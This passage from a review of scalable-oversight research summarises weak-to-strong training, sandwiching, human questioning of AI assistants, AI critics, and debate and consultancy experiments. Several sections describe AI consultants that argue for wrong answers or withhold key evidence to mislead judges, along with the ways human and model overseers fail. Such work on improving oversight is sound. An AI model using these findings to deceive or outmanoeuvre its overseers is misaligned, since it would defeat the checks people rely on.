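where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For models that are right 85% and 70% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.64. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 75% of items, $k$ is 0.11/0.36, or about 0.31. Independent errors give a score of 0. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

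Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the text tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They measured each student's gain over its starting accuracy, which was its accuracy after training only a final classifier. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors at the start, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain.

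Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. After the researchers controlled for that difference, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation in the gains. Similarity also varied mostly by task and little between pairs of models, so the 180 training runs are closer to 15 independent comparisons. Some other feature of the tasks could have affected both similarity and gain. Goel and colleagues say that establishing a causal effect would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

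The average accuracies are easier to interpret:

| | Average accuracy | Gain over the starting student |
|---|---|---|
| Starting student | 75.1% | – |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Oracle router between the supervisor and the student trained on true labels | 89.2% | +14.1 |

The supervisor was much smaller than the student but started out more accurate, because it had learned the task from true labels, so even this stand-in was not weaker in every way than the model it taught. A student that only copied the supervisor would have gained 4.1 points, more than half of the 7.4 the student actually gained.

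Goel and colleagues also tried three other small supervisors. On some tasks, these were less accurate than the starting student, and training on their labels made the student worse. Goel and colleagues left these supervisors out of their analysis, which is reasonable for a study of what predicts gains. But a system that already outperforms people before they train it may resemble the omitted cases more than the ones in the table.

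The last two rows show how much the supervisor could add in principle. Burns and colleagues had treated the performance of a student trained on true labels as the ceiling, but Goel and colleagues pointed out that the supervisor is right on some items that this student gets wrong. Using all of that knowledge would raise the ceiling by 2.9 points, from 11.2 to 14.1 points above the starting student.

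Even 2.9% may overstate the supervisor's knowledge. When Goel and colleagues retrained models on a different random half of the true labels, 10–11% of the predictions changed. If that figure holds for the strong student, two copies of it would each be right where the other was wrong on about 5% of items. A second copy could then be right on as many of the student's errors as the supervisor was. Zhong and colleagues found something similar with two copies of BERT-Large.

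The student trained on the supervisor's labels learned some correct answers that a comparison student trained on true labels got wrong. When the supervisor was right and the comparison student was wrong, the supervisor's student was right 42.2% of the time, compared with about 12% when both were wrong. But when the supervisor was wrong and the comparison student was right, the supervisor's student repeated the mistake about 28% of the time. In these disagreements, it was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to follow the supervisor when the supervisor was right as when it was wrong. It would have had to be about 3.4 times as likely to outperform the comparison student on them. Ordinary training is poor at separating a supervisor's correct labels from its mistakes, so people who had much more to teach would still need a better way to pass it on.

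### AI supervisors are becoming more alike

A small model's usefulness as a supervisor may also shrink as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers. On two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The result suggests that replacing one capable AI overseer with another will catch fewer additional errors as models improve. It doesn't directly measure the overlap between a small supervisor and a much stronger student, because the models in each group were similar in ability.

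Shared mistakes also distort grading. Goel and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters to mark written answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and 67% of those from a Llama model with 70 billion. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the smaller Qwen model scored only 41%, while the Llama model scored 51%. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. A judge tends to approve a mistake it would have made itself. People do this too, but they should approve fewer of an AI's mistakes if they tend to make different ones.

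### Which way the set-up biases a forecast

Training on true labels makes the small supervisor look better than many human overseers would. It learns the same task that researchers later test the student on, so its mistakes come from limited ability. A human rater may instead judge something else, such as whether an answer is convincing, and the resulting mistakes will tend to be biased in the same direction. True labels also help researchers choose their methods. Burns and colleagues checked results against them many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the text tasks as a safeguard.

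The small model's errors also make the results look better than they would with human raters, because the stronger model has difficulty copying them. Researchers' ability to inspect the small model's internals has the same effect. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using the weak teacher's internal representations to estimate which of its labels to trust. Developers have nothing comparable for a human rater and would have to rely on the person's stated confidence or agreement with other raters.

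The results also look worse than they need to because the small supervisor has little knowledge of its own to add, can't ask questions, and has to label every item. On the mixed tasks in the previous section, people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9–12.7% of items, compared with 2.9% for the small supervisors here. The tasks and models were too different for a direct comparison, but the small-model experiments probably tested very little of what a knowledgeable person could contribute.

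It is less clear how much it hurts the student when the supervisor has to label everything. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5–20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%. Discarding labels leaves the student less to learn from, and the remaining items may be too easy. When the researchers trained models on correct solutions to only easy chess puzzles, the models improved on the test puzzles overall but not on the hardest ones. An overseer who skips difficult questions would avoid many mistakes, but the student might then learn little about the questions where it most needs oversight.

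## Experiments in which people question, check and revise

The supervisors in the training experiments were passive labelers. Experiments with people as active overseers can show how much they gain by asking questions, looking for evidence and reconsidering their answers. How long any advantage lasts depends on where it comes from. Being able to check a claim against a source should stay useful as AI improves, but knowing a fact that the AI lacks may no longer help once the next model is released.

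### Cotra's proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to practice overseeing superhuman AI before it exists. Researchers choose a model whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts must oversee the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. If it falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

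Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, repeat Cotra's example of medical advice. GPT-3's training data included far more medical research than any clinician could read, along with debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical journal. The eventual aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade a system that is more capable than all of them.

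Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

The researchers hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering high-school to professional subjects. The other five answered questions about short stories, with five minutes for a story that would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The assistant, a chat model with 52 billion parameters, had the full text of the story. Participants could ask it anything and could reset the conversation to clear its earlier answers.

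| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, reasoning in steps, best of 20 attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among people with the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than its best solo performance on both tasks, an example of complementarity. The participants' notes suggest how they did it. They learned to trust the model on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting in between, to see whether the replies were consistent. For the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for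 an unusual word the model had mentioned.

The sample was tiny, and Bowman and colleagues excluded two people from the results. Without help, one had scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the story questions. Both were better than the model, so they didn't fit the design. They also did better alone than the remaining participants did with the model. The researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, which real overseers of a superhuman system wouldn't have. Participants probably didn't learn much from this, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

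The participants were also overconfident. When the weighted vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. Using these answers as training labels would teach the student many mistakes.

### Where the ten points came from

Some of the benefit of adding a person came from getting the model to reason. Compared with asking the model directly, adding a person raised accuracy by 18.2 points on the exam questions and 17.6 on the stories. Without a person, having the model reason in steps and picking the best of 20 attempts raised accuracy by 8.4 and 7.7 points. On the exam questions, the model also saw five solved examples. Developers now train many models to reason before they answer, so a person who asks a current model to do so would add less.

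On the exam questions, the rest may have come from what the participants already knew. People alone were right on 57.2% of these questions and the best version of the model was wrong on 34.4%. If their errors were independent, people would have been right and the model wrong on about 20% of questions, twice the gain Bowman and colleagues measured. A person could gain much of that 20% without questioning the model, by giving their own answer when they know it and accepting the model's when they don't.

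*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one turn with the assistant, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. People may talk longer about harder questions, so this doesn't show that the conversation did harm, but it weakens the idea that cross-examination produced the gain. If the gain came from people's own knowledge, it should shrink as models become more knowledgeable.

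Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation doesn't work for the stories, because the participants had no prior knowledge of them. In that task, the assistant could quickly find the relevant passage, and the person could read it and judge what it meant. An overseer who can check the source only needs the AI to point to the relevant passage, and can tell when it points to the wrong one.

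### Questioning without prior knowledge or sources

Recchia and colleagues then tested conversation with an AI assistant on questions people were unlikely to know anything about. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The assistant was GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. The instructions recommended the questioning strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues, and people spent about seven minutes on each question.

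People's accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The model alone would have scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its direct answers.

People did much better on the questions the model had answered correctly than on those it hadn't. The overall figures imply that they were right about 82% of the time on the first group. The second group contained 192 questions, one per person, and people got 72 of them right, or 37.5%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Conversation helped people mainly by persuading them to adopt the model's view.

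Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer from the model. In 20 of them, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the person had drawn out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 included slips, a rule violation and people who had learned nothing useful. Skilled questioning therefore corrected at most about a fifth of the model's errors.

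A model might be able to use some of this skill without a person. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations as examples and told it to imitate the person's strategy on 72 new questions, where it normally scored 75%. The best participant's conversations raised its score to 84.9%, but this was the best result from 192 people, so some of it may have been luck. That participant's conversations were unusually long and had mostly led the model to reconsider its first answer, which developers can also prompt it to do. Looking for contradictions would also work less well against a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, or one that is competently hiding something.

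### Adding a search engine and more time

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers weren't allowed to use other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

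| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with web research and GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with web research, GPT-4's answer and its list of questions | 73% |
| People with web research only | 73% |

The bottom row comes from a separate group of just ten people, so the comparison is rough. Web research seems to have helped laypeople do almost as well as the model on specialist questions, while those who talked with GPT-3.5 in the first experiment scored four points below the model. The researchers changed the tools and the time together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

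GPT-4 was about as accurate as people with web research, so there should have been a good chance to improve accuracy by combining the two. If their errors had been independent, people would have been right and GPT-4 wrong on about 18% of questions. But people who had both the research and GPT-4's answer did no better than either source alone.

This probably happened because people saw the answer before they started looking. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the added confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. When an explanation is mostly accurate but its conclusion is wrong, a search will confirm many of its claims. People also seem to have relied on the model. Individual scores had a standard deviation of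 4 points among those who saw only its answer, compared with 12 in the group without AI. Two people without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers.

Overseers could do the research first and see the AI's answer afterward. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study did something similar on their own, asking the assistant for individual facts before asking what it thought the answer was. Researching first would preserve the disagreements that an overseer needs to investigate, though it takes more work than checking an existing answer.

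GPT-4's list of questions didn't help. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to be useful to a layperson. In the first wave of the study, people with the list were slightly less accurate than those without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers introduced the bonus and changed the instructions.

### Critics that point to a flaw

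An AI critic gives the overseer more specific help by naming a particular flaw to look at. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries in 2022, and Bowman and colleagues cite that work as evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of code. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program was supposed to open only files inside a safe directory. It checked whether the file's path began with the directory's name, so a user could get past the check by creating another directory with a name that started the same way. A reviewer might easily overlook that line, but once the critic, CriticGPT, has pointed it out, they can see the problem without searching the whole program.

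In code with naturally occurring model errors, reviewers preferred the critics' comments to human comments in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They contributed by rejecting false reports rather than by finding more bugs. This is easier than reviewing a program from scratch, and it remains useful as long as the person can tell real bugs from false ones.

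### Reading two sides of an argument

A critic may be wrong, so debate adds a second system to respond to it and defend the opposing answer. The early tests used people in all the roles because the available models couldn't argue well enough.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Depending on the condition, the 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story alone, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

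Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments brought no improvement. So the judges benefited from the relevant evidence, but not from explanations of what it supposedly proved. A quarter of those who answered a survey afterward said they had distrusted the arguments, but they were no more or less accurate than the others.

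Parrish and colleagues' design also helps to separate the effects of time and practice. In pilot rounds, changing the time limit to 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference. Judges' accuracy rose by about four points in every condition between their first ten questions and their last ten, a small gain that may only reflect familiarity with the task.

One reason for the failure might have been that the arguments didn't respond to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes for each decision. They kept the better half of 32 freelancers as judges. Judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first round of arguments and 72.2% after the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers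 raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges declined to answer more often, but arguments still made no real difference.

### Debates that the judge could steer

Michael and colleagues got a better result the following year. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. On each turn, the judge stated how likely each answer was.

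Debate was compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The consultant had twice as much space per round as each debater, so the judge got as much text per round as in a debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and consultancies lasted 4.

This design differed from that of Parrish and colleagues in four ways. The debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked another round in which the opponent could expose the lie. The judge could demand an answer to a specific point. The judge also couldn't read the story and had to rely on the debaters, while the earlier judges could learn something by skimming it. Finally, Michael and colleagues used experienced competitive debaters instead of freelance writers. All four changed together, so nobody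 can say which of them mattered.

The two studies also compared debate with different alternatives. Parrish and colleagues compared it with giving judges no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with giving them a single untrustworthy consultant. Judges who saw the debaters' quotations without any argument could quite possibly have done nearly as well. But the amount of evidence quoted can't explain debate's advantage over consultancy, because consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did. In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence. A debater can't do this as easily when the opponent has read the same story.

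Confidence was a problem even for these judges. After choosing to continue $t$ times, a judge who gave the correct answer a probability $p$ received a score of

$$\log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

A judge who answered 50–50 without asking anything would score −1. Debate judges averaged −0.89, and consultancy judges did worse than that baseline, at −1.24. Extra rounds account for no more than about 0.2 of that loss. The rest comes from confident mistakes, which the score penalizes heavily. Giving the correct answer a probability of 10% scores −3.3, while giving it 90% scores only about 0.85 higher than 50–50. So a judge can be right 74% of the time and still report probabilities that are worse than useless to someone who relies on them.

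Many of the mistakes in the debates looked avoidable. In a third of these mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply. In 46%, the honest debater had missed evidence that would have helped. More patient judges and more skilled debaters might therefore reduce mistakes, although a more skilled debater could also defend the wrong answer more effectively.

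That trade-off appeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less of the story and often repeated itself. It was also bad at lying, since judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Testing with a weak liar makes consultancy look safer than it would be with a stronger system, and leaves debate little room to do better.

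The judges began with almost no opinion about the stories, whereas later work tested people who already had opinions on the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or skeptical views. The study found that debate led to more accurate verdicts in both groups, and that mainstream judges benefited more. Among mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong verdict, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0% and debate raised it by 9.9%.

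Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because half of the advice is wrong by design. Developers would more often have a system that chooses its own answer and is usually right. Researchers call this arrangement open consultancy. Debate then has to produce more accurate judgments than a person would reach by simply trusting the system. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had been more accurate than simply trusting a modern frontier model. In their first experiment, half of the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments made them more accurate where the model's answer had been wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

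### When the assistant is better at the whole task

Broader research suggests that people often make results worse when they work with a system that outperforms them. Recchia and colleagues summarize a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when the person was more accurate than the AI, and usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People working with AI also lost accuracy on decisions but gained on creating content. The average loss disappeared when the reviewers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so it isn't inevitable.

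This pattern makes sense if people are better at judging when to take advice on subjects they know. People can still contribute after an AI has surpassed them overall. The contractors at OpenAI removed false alarms from a critic that found more bugs than they did, and some people who questioned GPT-3.5 caught its contradictions. In both cases the human contribution was narrow, and in the GPT-3.5 conversations it was smaller than the harm from accepting bad answers. An overseer who handled only the flagged bugs or detected contradictions, and left the other answers alone, might keep the benefit and avoid that harm.

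Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Bowman and colleagues used a chat model from 2022, and Recchia and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. In the previous comparison, raters who saw several possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much newer model, corrected fewer of its errors than raters who worked alone. However, they could only read its answers, so that result doesn't show how people do when they can question the model.

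An overseer may also be unable to check the work at all. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that required human review can provide false assurance in that case. Programs that let people run code or search for evidence address part of this problem, but they take time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers took about 20 minutes per question and earned $17.50 for each. At that rate, checking a thousand answers would take more than 330 hours and cost $17,500, and the labels would be slightly less accurate than the model's own.

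## Experiments that put people and small models in the same role

The human overseers in these experiments had different tasks, tools and helpers from the small models, which makes the results hard to compare. A more direct test keeps the task and procedure the same and changes only the overseer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Like Michael and colleagues, they asked questions about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. In debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. In consultancy, one copy argued alone, with twice as many words per round. For every argument, the system wrote 16 versions and used the one that GPT-4-Turbo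 rated most persuasive.

GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest of the model judges. The researchers picked the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. After five weeks of earlier rounds, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 test questions.

| | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
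| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (from an earlier study) |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, but the exact match is partly luck. People's 60% accuracy without debate comes from a separate run with 24 questions, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could have moved it by several points. The gains also look less equal by other measures. Debate removed 54% of the models' errors and 70% of the people's. It closed 63% of the gap between the models' accuracy without debate and their accuracy with the whole story. For people, that figure is between 70% and 97%, depending on whether they would have scored 100% or 89% with the story.

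### What the equal gain supports

The judges in this experiment lacked information, not skill. Khan and colleagues describe them as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters, and the strongest judge was the same model as the debaters. Any competent reader will do better after seeing the relevant lines of a story, so one would expect similar gains for people and models. The result supports using a capable model in place of people to test how well a protocol passes on information. It is little help in predicting how people will do when they have all the facts but can't follow the argument.

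The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge GPT-4's debates on questions with no hidden text. Debate brought no improvement, and they suspected that Claude 2 couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. No people judged those debates, but Carro and colleagues compared people and models without hidden text and found that only the people corrected their judgments through debate. People and models might therefore not benefit equally from debate on questions without hidden stories.

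Even with hidden stories, the results from model judges were misleading about consultancy. A single consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points but the models' by only 6. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 22 points with model judges, compared with 10 points with people. Part of this difference may arise because GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of the 16 versions of the consultant's argument, which made a dishonest consultant's arguments better suited to persuading a model judge than a person.

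### What questions and extra judges added

Letting the judge ask questions did not improve accuracy. People who could comment or ask questions between debate rounds were exactly as accurate as people who only read a finished transcript. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions on a larger set of 400 items, every model judge became less accurate.

The consultancies also make it possible to compare people and a model as questioners. In one version GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and in the other the human judge did. A person made the final decision in both. Khan and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two versions. In 74% of the consultancies that misled people, the questioner failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

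So in this setting, an experiment with a passive judge would not have underestimated how well people do when they can ask questions. But the judges could intervene only twice, and they couldn't extend the debate or read the story. Verified evidence seems to have mattered more than conversation. Model judges did better when debaters could quote but not argue than when they could argue but not quote. Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with people.

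Combining several judgments helped people more than it helped the model. A majority vote among repeated judgments by GPT-4-Turbo removed 19% of its errors. Pooling up to six people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised their accuracy after debates from 88% to 95–98%, removing more than half of their errors. This is probably because different people make different mistakes, while one model tends to repeat the same ones. Khan and colleagues left open the possibility that some of the gain came instead from averaging over good and bad performances by the debaters. Either way, one model's verdicts don't reliably show how accurate a panel of people could be.

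### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also compares people with model judges, using true-or-false claims about COVID-19. After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time, GPT-4o 69.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model with seven billion parameters, 70.7%. On accuracy alone, Qwen2.5-7B seems to be an excellent substitute for a person.

However, people and GPT-4o reached the same verdict only 67.9% of the time, not much more than the 58% or so expected from two judges with the same accuracies and independent errors. If these accuracies hold for the verdicts that were compared, only the person was right in about 16% of cases and only GPT-4o in another 16%. Choosing the correct verdict whenever they disagreed would then give 86% accuracy. Some of this disagreement must be chance, since each verdict came from one person and two people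 would also sometimes disagree. Without knowing how often two people disagree, we can't tell how much of the disagreement with GPT-4o reflects a lasting difference between people and the model.

The researchers also tried to make GPT-4o more like the participants by giving it personas with a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters also knew the persona, the model's accuracy after debates rose to 78.5%, but its agreement with people was 66.1%, no higher than before. In consultancies, the personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

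As in the study with hidden stories, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger with the model judge than with people, at 19 points for Qwen and about 10 for people. Two studies with different tasks and judges have found this pattern, so experiments that use only model judges may overstate how bad one-sided advice is for people, or how much they need debate.

### Which biases people share with model judges

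Khan and colleagues found that model judges favored longer arguments, even when they were of lower quality. The judges also sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Weaker models often changed their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. People showed little of this order effect after a debate, and GPT-4-Turbo showed about as little. The researchers did not run an equivalent test of length with people, but 56% of survey respondents said that longer arguments were easier to judge.

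Model judges were consistently overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict and just as confident in the opposite one after the answers swapped positions. The human judges were slightly underconfident after debates. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of them. But the people who judged COVID-19 claims were overconfident after both debates and consultancies, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. Calibration may depend on the judges' training and how strong their existing opinions are.

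People and models may be equally inclined to believe a single adviser, or "consultant". *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. In the COVID-19 consultancies, the results for each group of sessions imply that people sided with the consultant in 327 of 448 cases (73%). The tasks were different, so the close match is a coincidence, but the figures suggest that deference isn't a fault unique to models.

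A model can agree with people about which work is better but disagree about how good it is. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), people and models rated the same debate speeches. Some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters did slightly better. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. This wouldn't affect a developer who only ranks answers, but if a developer rewarded every answer above a fixed score, the model would reject work that people accept.

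Human and model judges can also differ in which debaters they find persuasive. Khan and colleagues gave debaters Elo ratings based on how often they convinced model judges. They then had people judge debates by two of the weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart, and the results were almost the same for both. The broader trend did hold for people as well as models, with stronger debaters leading to more accurate verdicts.

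Differences between a model judge and people are a problem when the judge supplies the training signal. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned a GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts from the two studies of hidden stories. This made the judge more accurate and better calibrated, so human data can correct some of a stand-in's faults. They then trained a small Llama model to win debates in front of that judge, using the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge's accuracy rose by four points, and training the debaters required no true answers. But the training rewards a debater for whatever convinces this particular judge. Unless the judge shares people's weaknesses as well as their accuracy, the experiment won't show which arguments would fool a person.

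### Experiments with only model judges

Kenton and colleagues used only models as judges and named the lack of human judges as a limitation. Using models let them make about five million model calls across nine tasks, a scale that would not be feasible with human judges, but the results might not apply to people.

The weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than when it answered alone, even when the debaters had an article that it couldn't see. The debate contained useful information, but the model seems to have been too weak to use it. Using Gemma as a stand-in for people would have led to the wrong prediction that debate couldn't help them with hidden text. They also suspected that developers' usual training prepares models to answer questions directly rather than to weigh two sides of an argument. If so, debate may have helped only a little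 on tasks without hidden text partly because the models weren't used to the format. People have more experience of hearing both sides of a dispute, so they could do better.

The same experiments tested consultants that chose which answer to defend. Model judges believed these consultants about as often when the consultants were wrong as when they were right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who questioned GPT-3.5 were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the tasks and models differed too much to tell whether people are better at this than model judges.

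*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) asked when debate helps a weak judge produce more accurate labels for use as training rewards. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, another copy of that model, said whether it agreed. A weaker model judged the solution. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The researchers measured the judge's labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

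| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

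In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge largely stopped checking. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair.

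The study covered only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so its results can't separate the effects of the two conditions or rule out general ability as the explanation. Elasky and colleagues also didn't train a model on the labels. Still, researchers could easily test the conditions with people by measuring whether the critic is better than the overseer and whether the overseer checks the critic's claims. The contractors who rejected an AI critic's false bug reports did check, but many of the raters who adopted Claude Sonnet 4.6's arguments in the study by Shi and colleagues probably didn't.

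In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. The judge had learned to use the critic's verdict but added little of its own, as one would expect if a judge has few skills the critic lacks. A person with uneven skills might catch mistakes the critic missed and so outscore it, so these results don't set an upper limit for people.

### Human labels, model labels and no labels

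For labeling, a direct test would train the same student on labels from people and from a small model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared human labels with those of a large model, and with no outside labels at all. Their method searches for a set of labels $D$ that the pretrained student itself finds coherent, and scores it by

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

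$P$ is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. $I$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $P$ and $I$. The search starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it.

One of the tasks used Alpaca, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. The researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, on three sets of labels:

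| Source of the labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, one per item | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% |
| The student itself, with the coherence method | 68.0% |

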